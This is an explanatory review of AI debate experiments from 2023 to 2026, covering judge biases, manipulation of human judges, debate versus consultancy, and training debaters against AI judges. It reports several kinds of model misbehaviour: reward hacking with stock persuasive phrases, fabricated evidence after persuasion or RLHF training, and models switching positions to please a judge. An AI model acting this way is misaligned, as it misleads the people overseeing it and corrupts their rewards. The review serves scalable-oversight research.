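Carro and colleagues calculated Elo ratings in the same way as Khan and colleagues:

| Debater | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. But o3 was one of the poorer raters of debate speeches among the strong ones, so a model that argues persuasively isn't necessarily good at recognising what people consider a good speech.

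The researchers then rated each model as two players, one defending the model's own view and one arguing against it. All four models were rated higher when defending their own view. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own views, but it fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own view. The researchers report significance tests for the differences between models, but not for the difference between a model's two roles.

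Swapping sides balances a contest between two debaters, but it doesn't make this comparison fair. A model's own view stays the same whichever side it argues, so if that view is easier to defend, the model will do better on that side for that reason alone. The four models also seem to have agreed on many questions, since the researchers could group the questions by the moral rule the models put first, such as not breaking the law. In that case, the side the models favoured was often also the side most readers would favour.

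The debaters' instructions may have added to the difference. The researchers told the debaters that the judge was someone likely to disagree with the model's own view, such as a vindictive person for a question about punishment. They wanted to see whether models would switch sides to please the judge, and the models often did. But the real judge never received this persona and was told to be objective, so a debater arguing against its own view may have written for a judge it wrongly expected to be sympathetic.

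### The advantage of speaking second

In sequential debates, the second speaker won more often than expected by chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing had 290 debates, so an even split would give each position 145 wins, and about 162 wins would be statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards the second speaker.

Speaking second might help because the second speaker can answer every argument the first makes, and its own last argument goes unanswered. Its arguments might also look better to a rater simply because it had more to respond to, and a sequential debate would then be a poor way to compare the quality of the two sides.

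A judge may also prefer an argument simply because it comes second. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with legal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Two models each wrote an argument without seeing the other's, so neither could rebut the other. Reversing the order still changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a successor to the judge in the 2025 debates, chose the side presented first only 41% of the time. Some other models favored the side presented first.

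The sequential debates also may not separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of the side defended. The first speaker chose which side to defend, and the second speaker got the other one. Because of the persona, the first speaker often chose the side that it disagreed with. Carro and colleagues had each model open once and argue that this rules out any effect of who defended what. But if both models choose the answer that would please the persona, the second speaker always defends the other answer, whichever model it is. If the models and the judge also find that answer more reasonable, the second speaker will win more often even if speaking second is no help.

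The advantage of speaking second may therefore be smaller than it looks. A cleaner test would assign the sides in advance and have each model defend each answer twice, once speaking first and once speaking second.

### Arguments against a model's own view scored higher

To measure quality independently of who won, the researchers also showed GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, pairs of arguments from the debates. One model had written both arguments in each pair on the same question, one for its own view and one against it, so a difference between the two can't come from one writer being more skilled.

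GPT-5-chat didn't know who had written the arguments or what the writer's view was. It compared each pair on four criteria, one at a time:

| Criterion | The argument GPT-5-chat had to pick | The argument it picked more often | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global relevance | The one that adds more to an understanding of the topic | Against the writer's own view | p < 0.0001 |
| Clarity | The one that stays on the issue and uses clearer language | Against the writer's own view | p < 0.0001 |
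| Evidence | The one with better facts and examples | Against the writer's own view | p < 0.0001 |
| Strategy | The one that attacks its opponent less | For the writer's own view | p = 0.0027 |

The last criterion describes style rather than quality. GPT-5-chat picked the argument for the writer's own view as less attacking in 53.6% of pairs, so models attacked slightly more when arguing against their own view. Three pairs for each of the four models on 145 questions gave about 1,740 comparisons, enough to make even this small difference statistically significant. For the same reason, the very low p-values for the other three criteria don't show that those preferences were large.

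Carro and colleagues don't mention showing each pair in both orders, which they did with the debate judge. If one kind of argument usually came first, a preference for that position could have affected the results. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since the preference between the two kinds of argument reversed on the fourth criterion.

These ratings also bear on the worry that the honesty-trained debaters of 2024 argued half-heartedly for wrong answers. When models argued against their own view, another model rated their arguments clearer and better supported. This is some evidence against half-heartedness, at least on moral questions where the models were forbidden to concede.

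### Why the better-rated arguments lost

Carro and colleagues call this result a paradox and suggest that it may be related to the effort of lying. People find lying mentally demanding, and their lies are often longer and more elaborate than the truth, which could make them look like better arguments. The researchers doubt how far this applies to AI models. The limit of about 200 words also left debaters little room to write longer text, though they could still include more detail within it.

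A similar explanation doesn't require the models to experience anything like the strain of lying. Someone arguing that a judge should refuse a bribe can appeal to a rule everyone accepts, while someone arguing that the judge should take it needs special circumstances, examples and consequences. The argument for taking the bribe will contain more evidence and may teach the reader more about the question, but it may still be unconvincing.

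The judge may also have favoured one answer from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked its more common answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average in simultaneous debates, with 24 judgments per question, and 85.9% in sequential debates, with 12. A judge that flipped a coin would average about 58% and 61% respectively, because one answer usually comes out ahead by luck. The choice of debaters therefore mattered much less than the question. The debaters still had some effect, because every pair in the simultaneous debates would have tied after swapping sides if the judge had always picked the same answer to a question.

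Carro and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That may be right, but a judge with no prior opinion would also be consistent if one side always had the better case. They could have distinguished these explanations by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku each question without a debate. Suttle and Lillis did ask their judges to decide cases without arguments, and most gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time, even though the cases had divided real courts.

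The paradox largely disappears if Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, agreed with the debaters on most questions. A model defending its own view would then usually have been arguing for the answer the judge already favored, and could have won with a plain argument even when the other side's was more thorough.

The split may also partly reflect differences between the models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and GPT-5-chat compared the arguments. Having each model do both tasks would show how much. But a single model might have given both results, because the tasks were different. The debate judge had to decide which position was right, while GPT-5-chat had to decide which argument was clearer or better supported, and it is consistent to find an argument clear and its conclusion wrong.

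Finally, GPT-5-chat judged the arguments outside the debate, without the opponent's replies. An argument with an impressive example looks strong until an opponent shows that the example is irrelevant. None of the criteria covered how well an argument answers the other side or whether its premises are acceptable, although both belong to the usual definitions of quality. Debaters may have lost because of these weaknesses, in which case the ratings on clarity and evidence could be accurate without reflecting what decided the debates.

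The judge's lean and the difference between the two tasks seem the most likely of these explanations, but the published results don't separate them.

### A model's own view is not the truth

Carro and colleagues see the higher win rates as support for the assumption behind debate, that lies are harder to defend than to expose. But in their experiment, a lie is an argument against the model's own view, and that view may be mistaken. If models argue best for whatever they already think, then when both debaters share a mistaken view, the one defending it will have an advantage over the one defending the truth.

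Because the questions have no correct answers, the researchers couldn't measure judge accuracy or check how often the models' views were right. The same design would be more informative on questions with known answers. Researchers could compare a model defending a correct answer it rejects with one defending a wrong answer it accepts, to see whether persuasiveness depends more on the answer being correct or on the model believing it.

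No person judged the debates or rated the arguments. The researchers acknowledge that a model may be a poor substitute for people on subjective questions, where a judge's own opinions matter a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed only moderately with the human ranking of the debate speeches, and Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-chat. People might have picked different winners or preferred different arguments, so the difference between winning and rated quality is so far a finding about two models.

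## How wording and prior belief sway the judge: experiments of 2025 and 2026

In the moral-dilemma debates of 2025, a single model was the judge, and the side it already leaned toward on each question seems to have affected the verdict more than who was arguing. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 used human judges to examine how much a verdict depends on how a debater presents a case, and how much on what the judge believed before reading it.

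### Rewriting one side of a detective story

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four short detective puzzles. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had most often believed guilty.

In one puzzle, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with very large pockets.

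Each side speaks three times, first describing the case, then accusing its suspect, then rebutting the other side. Debaters may interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. Judges know the story only from the debate.

For each puzzle, Liu and colleagues had a model write a plain debate from a plan that listed the facts and reasons for each turn. The model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The opening descriptions and the other side's turns stayed the same. Each of the four puzzles had 16 altered debates, because there were four kinds of manipulation, each in two versions and applied to either side. This gave 64 altered debates and four plain ones.

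In an ordinary debate, a debater who writes at length or sounds like an expert may also have the better case, so it is hard to tell from a win how much style mattered. Here the same accusation appears in a plain and an altered form against the same opponent. Each manipulation supports the right accusation in half of the debates and the wrong one in the other half, so if judges favour the altered side, it can't be because that side is more often right.

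### How far the verdicts moved

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who read implausibly fast or failed a question about the story. Each person judged one debate and earned $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus if they named the real culprit.

The side that spoke first won 67% of the votes when its own turns were altered and 50% when its opponent's were. Altering a side's turns raised its vote share by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which is half of that gap.

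The plain debates fit this result less well. The first side won 71% of the votes in them, compared with 67% when its own turns were altered, so the alteration didn't help it. Altering its opponent's turns lowered its share by 21 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, and the difference between 71% and 67% could easily be chance. Still, the researchers' statistical model assumes that a manipulation helps the first and second speaker equally, and the raw figures give little support for that assumption.

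The results for each manipulation were:

| Manipulation | What changes on the altered side | Estimated gain in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Later arguments keep returning to one early point | 9.2 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | The facts stay the same, but the reasoning contains a common error | 7.1 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Ordinary facts appear in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | 0.201 |
| Length | The case includes an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | 0.052 |

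None of the four manipulations has a significant effect alone, and the differences between them are well within chance (p = 0.956). This matters because some of them change more than the wording. The longer version adds another reason with supporting facts, and a judge may sensibly find two reasons more convincing than one. The fallacies keep the facts the same but make the argument less sound. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, and it has no established effect on its own. The overall result therefore shows that judges respond to how a debater makes a case, but it doesn't show that they respond to vocabulary.

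The researchers also selected the manipulations for effectiveness. Six models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. So an average debater using the same devices would probably gain less than 8.6 points. The figure may be more realistic for debaters that use best-of-N sampling, like those of Khan and colleagues, because it selects arguments in much the same way.

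Judges named the real culprit in about 51% of both the plain and the altered debates. Half of the manipulations helped the correct side, so average accuracy didn't fall. But random guessing would do about as well, so even the plain debates weren't leading judges to the truth, and people who are nearly undecided are easy to sway. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same manipulations would win the debate for someone whose opponent had produced a decisive clue.

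### The altered arguments went unanswered

The other side's turns stayed the same, so it was still rebutting the plain accusation, not the altered one. If the altered side misstated its opponent's position, the opponent never pointed this out. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgments even when the other side can respond, but their debaters never had a chance to respond to the altered wording.

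This is a serious limitation because a reply might have made some of these devices backfire, as exposed lies usually did in the 2023 debates between people.

Judges were not good at noticing the devices without help. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. Those who did had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument, but a judge who has just rejected a side may also be more willing to call it biased. The judges who correctly named the altered side were no better at identifying the device used.

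Judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Judges who knew a lot about detective stories did somewhat worse than those who knew little.

In the 242 written explanations that Liu and colleagues analysed, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. But the dents in the carpet point to Fiona, the right suspect, so anyone who found them convincing would answer correctly. The advice would help only in cases where the physical evidence favours the truth.

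In one debate, the case against the colonel had been lengthened. The judge wrote that the colonel's pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". This is a reason about the evidence, as a careful judge should give, but it doesn't show whether the extra length made a difference.

Judges were also more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than second (41%). Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect, but they used only one speaking order for each story. The culprit's accuser went first in the necklace story and one about a missing quarterback, and second in two others. The first two stories may have been easier to solve.

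### Counting corrections and corruptions

The detective puzzles were new to the judges, so they had no opinion about the culprit before the debate. On many real questions people already have an opinion, and a debate can correct a judge who was wrong or mislead one who was right. Final accuracy combines both effects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from the group behind the moral-dilemma debates, counts corrections and new errors separately by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate.

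The questions concern ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. For each one, judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone has developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with the correct general belief. Judges then answered a narrower question, such as what American policy on supersonic passenger flight was in the 1970s. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, they answered the narrower question again. Other judges took part in a consultancy with the same model.

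The counts below follow from the study's percentages:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then misled | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The judges improved significantly with debate (p = 0.028), changing wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. Because they started below 50%, guessing again might also have improved their results somewhat, but they would then have changed right and wrong answers about equally often, as they did in consultancy.

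Debate did better than consultancy because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right, though it didn't correct more mistakes. Consultancy made judges more confident but no more accurate.

Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers both among judges with an incorrect general belief (13 of 36) and among those with a correct one (6 of 18). Accuracy rose more in the first group, from 20% to 44% compared with 62% to 70%, but that group had more wrong answers to correct. A false general belief made people more likely to start with the wrong answer, but there is no sign that it made them harder to correct.

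High confidence predicted accuracy better here than in the detective debates. In a larger sample that included judges who later discussed the question in groups, those who were at least 85% confident after reading the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Combining judges' answers also helped. When the researchers grouped the answers in threes and weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028).

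Requiring each debater to argue in line with its general statement as well as its narrow one probably weakened the dishonest side. The researchers imposed this rule because they feared that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position. In the supersonic example, the honest debater says that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and cites Concorde. The dishonest debater has to maintain that no such aircraft really worked, and writes, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its narrow claim, that the government had supported research into supersonic airliners and then given up on them as not viable, was much easier to defend. Congress did stop funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. A debater free to admit that Concorde flew could have built its case on that decision, and might have kept more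 judges on the wrong side.

### Model judges, with and without an assigned belief

The same study had models judge the debates. These are some of the results when they judged without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
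| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and just barely. Gemma, a small open model, fell from a fairly good score to about chance after reading arguments by a much stronger model.

The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. People started at 41% and had much more to gain. The contrast in the study's title therefore partly reflects how much the judges already knew.

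To imitate the human groups, the researchers also instructed models to hold either the correct or the false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate reinforced whichever belief the model was given. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with the false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with the correct one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with the false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with the correct one. A likely reason is that one side of a debate always argues for what the judge already thinks, so a judge inclined to keep its view can find support for it, whereas a consultant who argues against that view offers none.

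Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with the false belief, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some of these results may reflect how each model weighed these two conflicting instructions. A model told to believe something false may therefore not judge the way a person who sincerely believes it would.

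### Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people feel strongly. They selected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims as true or false, before and after a debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o, now long superseded, played all the debaters and consultants and had reference sources to cite. Judges could question it between rounds.

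| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that the benefit was greatest for judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap between debate and consultancy was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, 60% of mainstream judges abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not significant (p = 0.2).

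As in the later study, debate's main advantage over consultancy was that fewer judges abandoned right answers. Among judges who started with the right answer, 12% to 20% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy, depending on their initial confidence. The two methods did not differ significantly in how often they corrected wrong answers.

In the consultancies, the correct side also had an advantage, even without an opponent. When the consultant disagreed with the judge, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. GPT-4o may have argued better for true claims, or true claims may have had better sources. Either way, some of an honest debater's advantage does not depend on rebuttal.

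It is less clear how far the experiment tested strong prior beliefs. Mainstream and sceptical judges started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views hardly affected how often they were right about particular claims. One example in the paper is the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, which people could get right or wrong whether or not they believe in masks.

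The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably close to 4 on climate change.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and asked it to judge as that person would. After debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. But its verdicts matched those of the person it was imitating only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such a model is therefore a poor guide to which arguments persuade people, though it may be a useful judge.

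### When judges take detail as a sign of truth

People often trust a detailed account more than a vague one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this makes them easy to persuade, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

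The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached on how they argued (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

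Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether making many claims raises the chance that one suits the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

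Detail helps a judge find the correct answer only if it is harder to supply for a false answer than for a true one. That may often be the case for people, who have to invent false details and keep them consistent, but a language model can produce plausible false details about as easily as true ones. A judge impressed by detail would then reward whichever debater supplies more of it, and training debaters on that judge's preferences would encourage them to add detail.

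However, the listeners in these conversations heard only one side. In a debate, the opponent can attack every false claim, so a liar who makes 12 of them can be caught on any one. This protects the judge only if the opponent has room to answer. Refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it, and a debater with 100 words might deal with two or three. If judges give credit to unrefuted claims, as Michael and colleagues suggested, the claims an honest debater has no space to answer may even look stronger.

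Equal word limits prevent one side from writing more, but not from packing more claims into the same space. The lengthened detective arguments come closest to a test of extra detail within a debate. One additional reason added an estimated 11 points, but the opponent never replied to it. Because the facts behind that reason were real, judges who gave it weight were not necessarily making a mistake.

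## Rewarding debaters for winning: what training does to each side's arguments

The 2018 proposal presented debate as a way to train models, but most experiments haven't trained the debaters. They test models as their developers released them, or at most keep the best of several drafts. A few groups have now trained debaters to win, and their results give a better idea of how persuasive arguments for wrong answers can become.

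### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the simplest version, one model plays both debaters, writing a case for answer A and a case for answer B. The judge, usually another model, reads both and estimates the probability that each answer is correct. If the judge puts A at 70%, the case for A gets a reward of 0.7 and the case for B gets 0.3. An algorithm then adjusts the model to write more arguments like those with high rewards and fewer like those with low rewards. The adjusted model debates the next questions, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and having a model compete against itself is called self-play.

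The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If a new way of defending a wrong answer raises the judge's probability for that answer from 30% to 40%, the model learns from it just as it would from the same gain on the correct side. Conceding earns almost no reward, so training should also weaken the tendency to concede when defending wrong answers, which the 2024 debaters showed. Training can also gradually lead the model to arguments it would never have written before, whereas best-of-N can only choose among arguments it already writes.

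Training may therefore produce better arguments for wrong answers, if such arguments exist and the model can find them by trial and error. It may also teach the model to use something that sways the judge on any question, such as a tone of voice. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, without getting better at the task.

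### Stock phrases in 2023

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained debaters using Claude 2, a model long since replaced. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge couldn't see the stories they were about. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's.

In early runs, the judge stayed fixed while the debater trained, and the debater learned stock phrases that persuaded the judge. It would begin its case for a wrong answer by admitting that the other answer looked right at first glance, then claim that a closer look at the passage favoured its own. This opening contained no evidence from the story. Since the debater used it when defending wrong answers, it could apparently often tell which answer was wrong.

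The problem went away when the researchers trained the judge on the correct answers alongside the debater. They don't explain why, but a judge trained this way can learn that such a phrase usually accompanies a wrong answer, and treat it as evidence against that answer.

Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained in the same way but shown no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to use the arguments better. The debaters also won more often as they trained, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make a given judge more accurate. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training the judge.

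### Training on the judge's confidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that trained debaters made a judge more accurate. Its debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and now outdated. The debater first learned to imitate transcripts from the human debates of 2023 and the GPT-4 debates of 2024. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on people's verdicts because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The judge stayed the same while the debaters trained.

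Each side spoke twice. At each turn for the side being trained, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-reward speech in each pair, using a modified form of direct preference optimisation.

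The standard method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference:

target preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × difference in reward))

If one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the model should learn to prefer the first with 80% probability. If the figures are 70% and 69%, the target is only 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be due to chance. The training used 7,512 such pairs in each of two rounds.

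The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model rose by 4 points (p < 0.000001) on 433 questions not used in training, so the honest side gained slightly more from training than the dishonest side. The main results don't give separate win rates for the two sides, so they don't show how much better the arguments for wrong answers became. Small but consistent gains would be enough to produce the 82.5% win rate, because the two models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and a model won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%.

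### What the trained debaters and consultants learned

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, including the double consultancy described earlier. These are the averages over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half of the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
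| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for both answers accounts for 7 points of the 9-point accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate. Letting the debaters respond to each other adds at most 2 points. Judges were just as accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could respond, as in two-turn debates. The researchers conclude that rebuttals had little effect on the judge, either because the debaters weren't really refuting each other or because the judge didn't benefit when they did.

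After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, but more quotation did not always mean better reasoning. In one printed debate between two trained copies, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater argues that they hope to make money. It quotes the grandfather's complaint about their vehicle, "They never were any good", and explains that the family is unhappy with its investment. Unhappiness with the vehicle gives little reason to think they are travelling for profit.

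By contrast, consultants trained to persuade the same judge ended up quoting about 70% less than at the start, although this trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted text had already appeared in their first. The judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to about half the time, but became no more accurate.

GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, also judged the speeches. Its ranking of debaters from different stages of training closely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants had apparently learned, in part, what appealed to one particular judge, while debaters had learned something more general. Having an opponent may explain the difference, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

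Other studies of training without an opponent reported similar effects, though one is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model on QuALITY with a reward that imitated people's ratings. Afterwards, people with three minutes to check its answers accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones, up from 41.0%. The model's invented evidence had become more believable and its arguments more consistent. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claim, so these figures are weak evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reported that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs,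 whether or not it did so honestly, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication.

### Would the judge's verdicts make good rewards?

Training on a judge's verdicts can only work if the verdicts are right often enough. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. They did not train any debaters, so their results describe the reward a model would receive at the start of training.

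One model played both the proposer and a critic that was free to agree, and a weaker model judged the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added hard mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, and the gain in accuracy from using debate instead of consultancy.

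| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
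| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

The accuracy gain was significant in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are gpt-oss on code and the smallest models on both code and mathematics. But consultancy is a weak baseline on the mathematics problems, where every judge did worse when a proposer defended its own solution than when the judge saw the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate only brought the judge back to that solution-only level. With the smallest models, the judge would have done better with no arguments. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the largest gain on code from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1.

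Where debate helped on code and logic, it did so mostly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution the more important error to avoid in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded.

The failures are a warning about what training might do. When there was no critic, the gpt-oss judge reached most of its correct verdicts on code by checking the solution itself (67% to 82% of those reviewed). With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what it had been told. Even Qwen3.5-35B, a judge that benefited from debate, relied heavily on the critic. Its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong.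 Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since critics are wrong more often on those. But the researchers suspect that judges were often just accepting the critic's view without checking it.

That works well as long as the critic is trying to be right. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 human debates, objected in a comment that letting the critic agree makes the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. He argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which someone is trying to win. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they planned to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions.

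### Training a proposer against a critic

Google DeepMind researchers ran such a test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings serve as the reward. The debaters were copies of one model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that didn't change during training. The questions were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers used those answers to measure accuracy but not to set the rewards in debate.

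The proposer writes a solution and the critic responds to it. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The proposer may give any answer, but the critic is always rewarded for getting the solution rejected, so it is in the position of a dishonest debater when the solution is right.

The researchers compared this with training a proposer without a critic, and with training on the answer key, which they treated as a ceiling:

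| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The 2-point difference comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

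The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. The proposer's accuracy then stayed level, whereas without a critic it fell even as the proposer's reward kept rising. The researchers consider this stability more useful than the extra 2 points, because on a task with no answer key, developers couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

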